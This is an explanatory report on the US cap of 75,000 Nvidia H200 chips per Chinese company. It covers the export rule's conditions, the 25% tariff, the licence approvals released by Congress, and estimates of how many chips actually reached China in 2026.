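# What a cap of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips per company means for Chinese AI compute

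## What was the 75,000-chip cap, and where did it come from?

The 75,000-chip cap is a limit on how many advanced American AI chips any one Chinese company may buy. It applies mainly to Nvidia's H200. AI developers need thousands of such chips, often tens of thousands, to build a model like those behind ChatGPT and run it for the public. The US government has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Donald Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, and the cap came out of his officials' discussions about how many to allow.

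On 2 March 2026, Bloomberg reporters Hawkins and King wrote in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that the Trump administration had discussed letting each Chinese company buy up to 75,000 H200s. Shipments of AMD's MI325X, a similar chip, would count towards the same limit. China as a whole could still receive up to one million chips, a ceiling the administration had set earlier, but reaching it would take at least fourteen buyers. Most of the applications came from a few very large technology companies, which together could get at most hundreds of thousands of chips under the cap.

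Some officials thought limiting the number of chips mattered most. They had already secured the one-million ceiling, which was far below what Nvidia had proposed but above what many of them wanted. A million H200s in one place would still make one of the world's largest supercomputers, which is one reason the talks turned to limits on individual firms. Hawkins and King estimate that 75,000 chips would fill a mid-size data centre of roughly 100 megawatts. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw a little over half of that, and other equipment and cooling would use the rest.

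Nobody had published any of this as policy. The reporters cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that grants export licences, declined to comment. The BIS rule that governs these sales sets no limit per company, but officials can enforce one through licensing. Each export licence permits the shipment of a stated number of chips to a named buyer, and BIS decides on each application separately, so it can hold companies to a ceiling by never approving a larger number. Licence records that came out in November 2026 are consistent with such a ceiling. Alibaba's approval was for exactly 75,000 chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

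The March report also did not specify whether 75,000 was a yearly or a lifetime limit, or whether a parent company and its subsidiaries would share a single allowance.

### The chips, and how to count them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most of these are multiplications and additions of decimal numbers, each counted as one FLOP. Engineers measure the size of a computing job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. An H200's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits. With 8 bits per number, it is twice as fast but rounds more coarsely.

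The chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous amounts of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. Inference runs the finished model for its users. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The chips have to read weights from memory again for each new token they write, so memory speed (bandwidth) can matter more than FLOP/s for inference.

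Large training runs need a cluster, which is a group of chips linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a real job achieves only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, an H200 performs about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second.

Companies own a mix of old and new chips, and analysts often convert these into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

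The table compares the H200 with four other chips: the weaker one that Washington offered China earlier, AMD's rival product, one from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and the first of Huawei's Ascend 950 series. The figures are the makers' nominal specifications, rounded. The speeds exclude "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised number. Huawei announced its figures in September 2025, before the chip's release.

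| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak speed, 8-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 1,000 W |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |
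| Huawei Ascend 950PR | not announced | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | not announced |

At 8-bit precision, the H200 has about twice the peak speed of the Huawei chip and three times the memory bandwidth. Huawei also announced a sister chip, the 950DT, with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That closes most of the bandwidth gap, but the 950DT's peak speed is no higher. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and an H20 as 0.15.

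The cap is slightly odd because it counts chips regardless of their speed. AMD's MI325X comes to about 1.3 H100-equivalents, so a company that filled its whole allowance with MI325Xs would hold about 99,000 H100-equivalents on paper, a third more than one that bought only H200s.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 decision

The Biden administration introduced US export controls on Nvidia's AI chips in 2022, and the Trump administration kept them in place, according to the law firm Mintz in *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). The Biden administration worried that the Chinese military could use the chips, and it wanted to stop China from catching up in AI. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to stay within the US limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted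 the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress in December 2026 that the administration had expected 15% of the revenue from certain H20 sales. *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that Nvidia never paid this share on the relatively small number of H20s it shipped.

The number was small because Beijing did not want the H20. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told companies to stop buying it. This spared Huawei some competition. Some people in the White House concluded that the offer's failure had helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and they looked for a chip good enough for China to accept. Trump considered selling Blackwell chips, but several senior advisers talked him out of it.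 Hawkins and King describe the H200, which has about six times the computing power of the H20, as something of a compromise.

Trump announced on social media on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere. He wrote that Chinese leader Xi Jinping had "responded positively", DW reported. The United States would receive 25%.

The announcement gave no quantities and very little detail on conditions, so officials at Commerce and elsewhere had to set both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it "the president's deal" and would not give his own view of its reasoning. Hawkins and King wrote that over the next few months, officials added constraints to limit what many of them saw as the damage from the sales, while still following Trump's instruction. The per-company cap was one of these constraints. Nvidia accused bureaucrats of undermining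 the president, and at times complained that the terms were onerous enough to deter Chinese buyers altogether.

### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on 13 January 2026 and published it two days later. In the press release (BIS, 2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaces a presumption of denial, under which an exporter should expect a refusal, with case-by-case review for certain chips if the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met. Without that certification, the presumption of denial still applies.

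A chip must fall below two technical thresholds to qualify. The first is 21,000 for "total processing performance", which is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second is 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Based on the table's figures, the H200's total processing performance is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The MI325X's is about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just high enough to include it. The B200's is around 36,000, which is too high to qualify.

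The rule's only limit on quantity is that exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule compares shipments of the product, while the regulation compares total processing performance. These are equivalent for a single model of chip, since every unit performs the same. The US total runs from the chip's first commercial shipments in the US to the date of the application. So for one million H200s to go to China, US customers must have received at least two million. All Chinese buyers share this allowance, and the rule doesn't cap how much of it one buyer can take.

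A second group of conditions protects American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer for use in the United States. This condition covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not delay a Blackwell order to make room for H200s. The Chinese orders also may not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users. Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House committee on competition with China, raised the same worry about memory. He asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on whether the United States had enough HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200, and on how that affected licence approvals.

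Before any shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must test it in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It checks that the chips' speed, memory and connections are no better than the exporter declared. It may test only a sample from each batch, so most chips will go to China untested. Sampling is probably enough to catch a mislabelled product line.

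The conditions on customers are longer because people can use a data centre's chips remotely. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The buyer needs BIS's approval to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with any user not named in the licence.

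Finally, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no military user will have remote access to them. This condition drew the most doubt. At a House hearing the day after the announcement, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said it would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule*. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was wary of the sales too, but pointed to the ban on military users and the controls on remote access as real protections.

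The later evidence supports Pottinger. By March, Washington had designated, or planned to designate, three of China's four biggest technology companies as Chinese military companies, a label they reject. The rule does not mention that designation and relies on older definitions of a "military end user", so officials can license a company that another part of the government has put on a military list. There also seems to be little checking after delivery. When asked whether Nvidia had verified that H200s in China were with their authorised customers, Teter answered, "I don't think we have", and he knew of no reviews inside the country.

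### How the 25% charge works

The 25% that Trump had promised would go to the US government is legally an import tariff, though press reports often described it as a cut of Nvidia's revenue. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 through the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which places a 25% duty on a narrow set of advanced chips entering the United States. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses, so the duty applies mainly to chips imported for re-export.

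The United States collects money on chip sales to China through a 25% tax on imports to America, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips are made abroad, but the new licensing policy in the BIS rule covers only exports *from* the United States, after testing there. A chip shipped straight from Asia to China still faces the presumption of denial. The law firm Covington therefore reasoned in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) that importers would presumably pay the 25% when foreign-made chips entered the United States, before the chips were exported again under a licence. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they re-export, but Trump ruled out such refunds here.

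The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance bands. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), one band covers total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls in this band, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The other band starts at a total processing performance of 20,800, just below that of the MI325X.

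According to Teter, Trump had considered fees of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% for the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told him that 25% would make the sales unviable.

### No data centres abroad

Most of the H200 applications that Chinese companies had made by March were for use outside China, including Alibaba's plan to put H200s in data centres in Malaysia, according to Hawkins and King's sources. With H200s abroad, Chinese cloud companies could have competed for foreign customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2025 that the company's cloud business would be growing faster if it could get more AI chips, and that Tencent was keeping the ones it had for its own use.

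The administration refused, and the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for any company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there, even when the chips would go to a third country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told lawmakers that month that the rules do not let Chinese firms use the H200 "to build data centres overseas to compete with American hyperscalers", meaning the largest US data centre operators. Chinese companies may still rent advanced Nvidia chips owned by others abroad, and several do.

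The refusal makes the early demand figures harder to interpret, because a company that applied for chips in Malaysia might not want the same number in China. When Bloomberg asked Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance whether they would apply again for domestic use, none answered.

### What Alibaba and ByteDance had to do with the conditions

Some of the Chinese buyers commented on the terms before BIS settled them. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described this to Congress in a closed interview on 2 December 2026, and his account became public that month. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Teter proposed security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and asked whether they could comply. The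 companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented on a call with several US agencies.

The companies also wanted two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to act as intermediaries in the sales. The committee calls both reported Chinese front companies. When committee members raised reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. That response is startling because much of the January rule concerns which users inside China may have access to the chips.

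In its heading for this material, the committee claimed that Chinese military companies helped write US national security conditions. That goes further than the evidence, because it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the changes, as The News International noted in *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), drawing on Reuters. A department spokesperson replied that licensing officials routinely discuss proposed conditions with individual applicants and that the final conditions were detailed and strict, according to *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

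The reply does suggest that the drafts were terms for individual licences, which can go beyond the published rule. AsiaOne's account also refers to draft licence terms. A 75,000-chip limit would belong in such terms. But the committee's summary of the interview mentions only security conditions and the two intermediaries, and gives no sign that the Chinese companies saw the number or tried to change it.

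## How many chips did Chinese companies ask for, and how many were licensed?

By 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to Chinese companies, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about one in four, under 21 licences. Nine of those licences were for exactly 75,000 chips. The 75,000-chip figure that officials discussed in March had become a working limit on each licence, but not always on each company. ByteDance and Tencent each held two licences, which together covered 150,000 chips per company.

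The request figures are much harder to trust than the approval figures. Alibaba accounts for 950,000 of the chips requested, but in January it had reportedly told Nvidia it was interested in more than 200,000.

### Orders and prices before the cap

Within weeks of Trump's announcement, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. About 100,000 of the chips in stock were GH200s, which join a Hopper chip to one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors. Most of the orders came from large internet companies. Nvidia asked its manufacturer, TSMC, to make more.

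Nvidia's planned price made the H200 attractive to Chinese companies. It was about $27,000 per chip, depending on the size of the order, or around 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. An H20 module had cost about 1.2 million yuan, so buyers would pay 25% more for roughly six times the performance. They would also pay about 15% less than on the grey market, where comparable modules cost over 1.75 million yuan.

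Two million chips at $27,000 each come to $54 billion. Asia Times reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought the entire Chinese AI chip market could bring the company slightly less than that, $50 billion a year.

Alibaba and ByteDance each told Nvidia privately that they were interested in more than 200,000 H200s, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsquawk's *China is to reportedly approve some NVIDIA (NVDA) H200 purchases*. A cap of 75,000 would limit each company to less than 38% of that.

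ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. At 1.5 million yuan per module, 75,000 H200s would cost about 14 billion yuan, a seventh of that budget, and the whole budget would buy about 530,000. ByteDance may have meant to spend some of the money on other Nvidia chips, so 530,000 is the most H200s it could have planned to buy with that budget.

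### How firm were the orders?

The "orders" for two million chips were probably closer to statements of interest. Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, with no cancellations, refunds or configuration changes, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*. In special cases, a buyer could offer insurance or collateral instead of cash. On those terms, firm orders for two million chips would have meant committing about $54 billion before Beijing had agreed to let any in. In early January, Huang was still saying "if the purchase orders come".

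Other reports from that month also suggest that the companies had not settled on quantities. Beijing asked some of them to pause their orders while it decided how many Chinese chips they would have to buy alongside each H200 order. Later in January, regulators cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to discuss how many chips they would need, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). The three companies probably would not have needed that clearance if they had already placed binding orders.

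Beijing then approved more than 400,000 H200s for the three companies combined, according to Reuters' sources in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also puts the number at about 400,000. One of Reuters' sources said the conditions were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning their approvals into orders.

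The figure of 400,000 H200 chips is still useful because China's government agreed to it despite wanting to protect domestic chipmakers. It averages more than 130,000 for each of the three companies. The American cap would have allowed them 75,000 each, or 225,000 in total.

### The licence records

The US government normally keeps export licence applications confidential. By July 2026, BIS had given Congress a confidential list of the H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish licence records, using a provision that applies when secrecy would be against the national interest. Nvidia was under heavy scrutiny at the time over its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possibly diverting chips to China.

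Chinese companies requested 3.4 million chips and were approved for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The exact figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, which covers the H200 and the MI325X from December 2025 onwards.

The table shows the main approvals, with each buyer's largest known request in the last column. ByteDance's figure comes from the interest it expressed to Nvidia, while the others come from licence applications.

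| Buyer | Main business | Chips licensed | Largest known request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | social media, AI | 150,000 | over 200,000 |
| Tencent | social media, games, cloud | 150,000 | 445,000 |
| DiDi | ride-hailing | 99,780 | – |
| Alibaba | online shopping, cloud | 75,000 | 950,000 |
| Baidu | web search, AI | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | electric cars | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Others, including VNET and Linkwise | includes data-centre operators | 358,088 | – |
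| **Total** | | **879,868** | **3,444,160** |

The nine licences for exactly 75,000 chips total 675,000, or 77% of everything BIS approved. The other twelve average about 17,000 each. The nine identical licences are the best evidence that the cap was real, since so many buyers would not have arrived at the same round number on their own. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hold five of the nine. DiDi holds at most one, so at least three went to buyers in the "others" row.

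The cap made no difference to Baidu and BYD, which asked for fewer than 75,000 chips and were licensed for all of them. The strangest result is that DiDi, a ride-hailing company, got permission to buy a third more chips than Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business. DiDi's allowance would cost about $2.7 billion at the H200's reported price, and the company may never have intended to use all of it.

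The final number of approvals is probably higher. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive permission in July. The approvals up to 11 May had already used 88% of the one-million ceiling for all of China, so little room was left by July if officials were still observing it.

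Press reports before the release were less precise. In May, Reuters reported that the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. That is consistent with 21 licences, since some cover AMD's chip. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 units. The records for ByteDance and Tencent do not match that figure, counting either their Nvidia chips alone (75,000) or all their chips (150,000). BIS could have changed the allowances between May and August, but its own records are the better source for May.

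All of these are permissions. BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

### Why ByteDance and Tencent could get 150,000

BIS did not apply a shared limit to Nvidia and AMD chips, though officials had discussed one. ByteDance and Tencent each have one licence for 75,000 Nvidia chips and another for 75,000 AMD chips, under separate units of the group. DiDi's two licences also total more than 75,000 chips.

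The second licence allows more computing power on paper than the first because the MI325X is faster. Together, the two licences allow about 174,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3 times what 75,000 H200s provide.

Neither the committee's release nor the Commerce Department's statements in response to it explain the double licences. The January rule does not explain them either, since it names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips under the same review policy (Federal Register, 2026).

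The simplest guess is that BIS applied the limit to each application. Nvidia and AMD apply separately, so a buyer could then get 75,000 chips from each. BIS might instead have treated each subsidiary as a separate customer, which would explain why ByteDance and Tencent used different units. But then both companies could have obtained more Nvidia licences through other subsidiaries, and neither had done so by May. Officials may also have given up on a shared limit between March and May. A one-off oversight seems unlikely, because three groups were over 75,000.

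Alibaba's position is puzzling under any of these explanations, because it plainly wanted more chips and a second licence for AMD chips would have doubled its allowance. Perhaps AMD never applied on its behalf, or BIS had not approved the application by 11 May.

Data-centre operators such as VNET and Linkwise, which have their own licences, may install chips for other companies to use. A company that had reached its limit could therefore, in principle, rent more chips from them. BIS should know about such arrangements from the lists of remote users that exporters submit, but it is unclear whether it would count rented chips against the tenant's limit, since the reported cap was on purchases.

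### How much of the 3.4 million was real demand?

News organisations differ on what the total of 3.4 million chips covers. The Associated Press story *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) says it is the number requested in the 21 applications that BIS approved. J News Network says it is the number that companies applied to sell in the period. J News Network's reading seems more likely, because BIS says it told Congress about rejections as well as approvals. If the Associated Press is right, Nvidia and AMD asked for more than 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved less than a quarter of what they asked for.

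Tencent's applications show how confusing the numbers are. According to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, BIS approved the requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full and cut only Alibaba's, from 950,000 to 75,000. But J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. That story is bylined "automated staff reporter", so it deserves some caution, but it attributes the figure to an application the committee had highlighted.

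Both could be true. Nvidia made the 445,000-chip application eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before BIS published its conditions. Nvidia may have withdrawn it later, or BIS may have returned it without a decision, and a smaller application may have followed once the limit was known. BIS could then have approved the smaller request "in full". This is only an inference, but if it is right, the 3.4 million might include both the original request and its replacement.

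Requests for use abroad, which made up most of the applications by March, are a bigger problem. The records cover companies with Chinese parents as well as companies in China, so the total could well include the refused foreign projects. Part of Alibaba's 950,000 may have been for its planned data centres in Malaysia. Those chips would not have added to mainland China's computing power even if BIS had approved them all, although Alibaba could still have used them.

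A buyer that expects to receive only a fraction of its request also has a reason to ask for more chips than it needs, and a licence application does not oblige anyone to buy. Nvidia, which filed the H200 applications, also had good reason to request a large number.

Alibaba's figure looks inflated, at least as a plan for one year. At the reported price, 950,000 H200s would cost about 178 billion yuan, nearly twice what ByteDance planned to spend on all Nvidia chips in 2026. The request was also for more chips than Nvidia had in stock, and almost as many as the US government was prepared to allow for all of China. But a BIS export licence normally lasts four years, so Alibaba might have wanted to spread the purchases out.

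Alibaba therefore got 8% of the chips it applied for, but perhaps a third of the number it had told Nvidia it was interested in. The second figure is probably a better measure of the shortfall, because Alibaba gave Nvidia that number before the cap was reported, and it is in line with the 400,000 chips that Beijing approved for three companies.

The overall approval rate has the same weakness. Inquisitr reported that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the one-in-four figure as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly". Leaving out Alibaba alone raises the rate from 26% to 32%. If much of the remainder is foreign projects and replaced applications, BIS approved a considerably larger share of the chips that companies seriously wanted for use in China.

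### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, four of the approved buyers, were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies when the committee published the records. Their licences cover 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious national security review (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). He spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the records show only approvals.

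The timing also weakens his point a little. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list in February 2026, withdrew that version, and listed them again in June. According to ServerNews, the three were not on the list when BIS approved their licences. Tencent, whose 150,000 chips are 17% of the total, had been on it since January 2025. But licensing officials already knew from the February version what the Pentagon thought of the other three, so the June listing can hardly have surprised them.

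The Commerce Department defended its approvals by citing the extra security requirements in the January rule, and BIS said several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year. If the applications began on 19 December, the approvals in the records took less than five months, because BIS had granted them all by 11 May. Kessler had pressed his staff at BIS to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the agency "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little ...".

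The applications give his complaint some support. According to the committee, every application listed the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved user) as "low". Yet several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, the two suspected fronts, or a third firm, Aivres Systems, about which the committee also raised concerns. The New York Times later found that Maginfra and New Matrix had connections to companies under US sanctions and that their offices were empty, so a visit might have changed the rating.

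## How many of the licensed chips reached China?

Probably no more than about 120,000 of the licensed chips had reached China by late October. BIS had licensed 879,868 chips by May 2026, at least 150,000 of them AMD's. Nvidia's sales figures suggest that Chinese customers had bought between 89,000 and 122,000 licensed H200s by late October, and some of those may not have gone beyond Hong Kong. Several of China's biggest internet companies reportedly had about 10,000 each, although a typical licence allowed 75,000. None of the delivery reports covers AMD's MI325X.

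### From the first deliveries to the halt

No licensed chip had shipped by 11 May. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that deliveries had begun. The number delivered was very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that H200s for customers based in China brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Data-centre revenue was $89 billion, so these sales came to less than $0.9 billion.

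Beijing was also limiting purchases. In July, officials offered some companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek, permission to buy small numbers of H200s for training, The Information reported. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In January, Beijing had approved more than 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone.

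According to press reports, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 H200s each by August. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne on 6 November, one source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months. But two people said about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

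### How many chips does $2.4 billion buy?

At the reported price of about $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s, slightly more than the 75,000 the cap allows one company. The table uses the same price for each quarter since the licences began.

| Nvidia's quarter | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Share of data-centre revenue | H200s at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 26 April 2026 | none | 0% | 0 |
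| to 26 July 2026 | under $0.9 billion | under 1% | under 33,000 |
| to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% | about 89,000 |
| **Total** | **$2.4–3.3 billion** | | **about 89,000–122,000** |

The price is the weakest part of this estimate because it dates from December 2025, before Trump imposed the 25% tariff. If Nvidia had added the whole tariff to its price, $2.4 billion would have bought only about 71,000 chips. Kress said in August that the Hopper shipments were lowering Nvidia's profit margins, which suggests that the company absorbed at least part of the tariff. "Hopper products" could also include some H20s or other equipment sold with the chips.

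The estimate is nearly the same using the yuan price. Caixin converts the $2.4 billion to about 16 billion yuan, which would buy about 85,000 chips at 1.5 million yuan per eight-chip module.

Nvidia's sales up to July fit the delivery reports well, since ByteDance and Tencent's combined 20,000 chips are within the 33,000 limit. The next quarter is harder to explain because Nvidia sold far more chips than before, yet the big internet companies reportedly had about 10,000 each in November, the same number ByteDance and Tencent each had in August.

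Smaller shipments may have gone to many more buyers. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten companies, and 10,000 chips for each would total 100,000, which is within the range. If not, tens of thousands of the chips that Nvidia counted as sold were probably still in Hong Kong or with intermediaries. In either case, the sales are within the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly ready to allow.

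### Can there really be 600,000 chips in Hong Kong?

The Hong Kong stock is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion, about five times the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed sales to China. Those sales could account for the whole stock only if the chips had cost about $5,500 each.

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia has not sold most of the chips. It had about 600,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, excluding the 100,000 GH200s, so the stockpile could be largely the same chips. Nvidia's reported inventory is large enough to include them. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports total inventories of $39.7 billion on 25 October, up from $21.4 billion in January. Companies generally value inventory at cost, so if an H200 costs Nvidia between a quarter and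 a half of its selling price, 600,000 of them would account for $4–8 billion. But the inventory total does not show where the goods are, and Kress attributed its growth up to July to preparations for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

It would also be strange for Nvidia to do this. To use the licences, it would have had to bring the chips to the United States for testing and pay the nonrefundable 25% tariff, as much as $4 billion, before Beijing had agreed to let them in. It could probably have sold them elsewhere instead. Kress said in August that customers wanted more computing power than Nvidia could supply. By November, some customers were paying up to twice the original price to renew long-term rentals of Hopper chips, according to East Money's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call.

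The number of licences also casts doubt on a stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a legal shipment there needs a licence. BIS had approved at most 730,000 Nvidia chips by 11 May, excluding ByteDance's and Tencent's AMD licences. A stock of 600,000 and the at least 89,000 chips sold would together use up almost all of them. BIS approved more sales in July, which would leave somewhat more room.

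Chinese companies could have paid for chips that do not yet appear in the $2.4 billion, because Nvidia wanted full payment in advance and a company normally counts revenue only once the customer takes control of the goods. Or Nvidia might have sold the chips to server makers or distributors in other countries, who then moved them to Hong Kong, perhaps without a licence. Nvidia would not have counted those as licensed sales to China. But $16.2 billion is about 8% of its data-centre revenue for the two quarters, which is a lot to go unnoticed.

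The number could also be wrong. It comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The sources may have counted chips that customers had ordered or that BIS had licensed, as well as chips in storage. A stock of 60,000 would fit the other evidence much better because, together with a few deliveries of 10,000, it would roughly match Nvidia's sales. However, there is no evidence that anyone misplaced a zero.

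Shipping records or a statement from the owner could answer the question, but neither is public. The answer has a limited effect on estimates of China's computing power, because a chip in storage does no training or inference.

### The reported allowance of 100,000 per company

James reported in August that each company could have up to 100,000 H200s, while the usual licence in the American records is for 75,000. The higher figure may be Beijing's limit, because the report's headline refers to "import licenses", which China's government would issue. If so, a company could import only 75,000, because it would need permission from both governments.

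A weakness of this explanation is that Beijing could not have given even two companies their full 100,000 chips if it meant to allow fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials may have meant "up to" as a maximum that they never expected most companies to reach. The closest figure to 100,000 in the American records is DiDi's 99,780 chips across two licences, which is probably a coincidence.

Neither limit mattered much for companies that had received 10,000 chips. That is 13% of 75,000 and 10% of 100,000.

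### Why did Beijing hold back?

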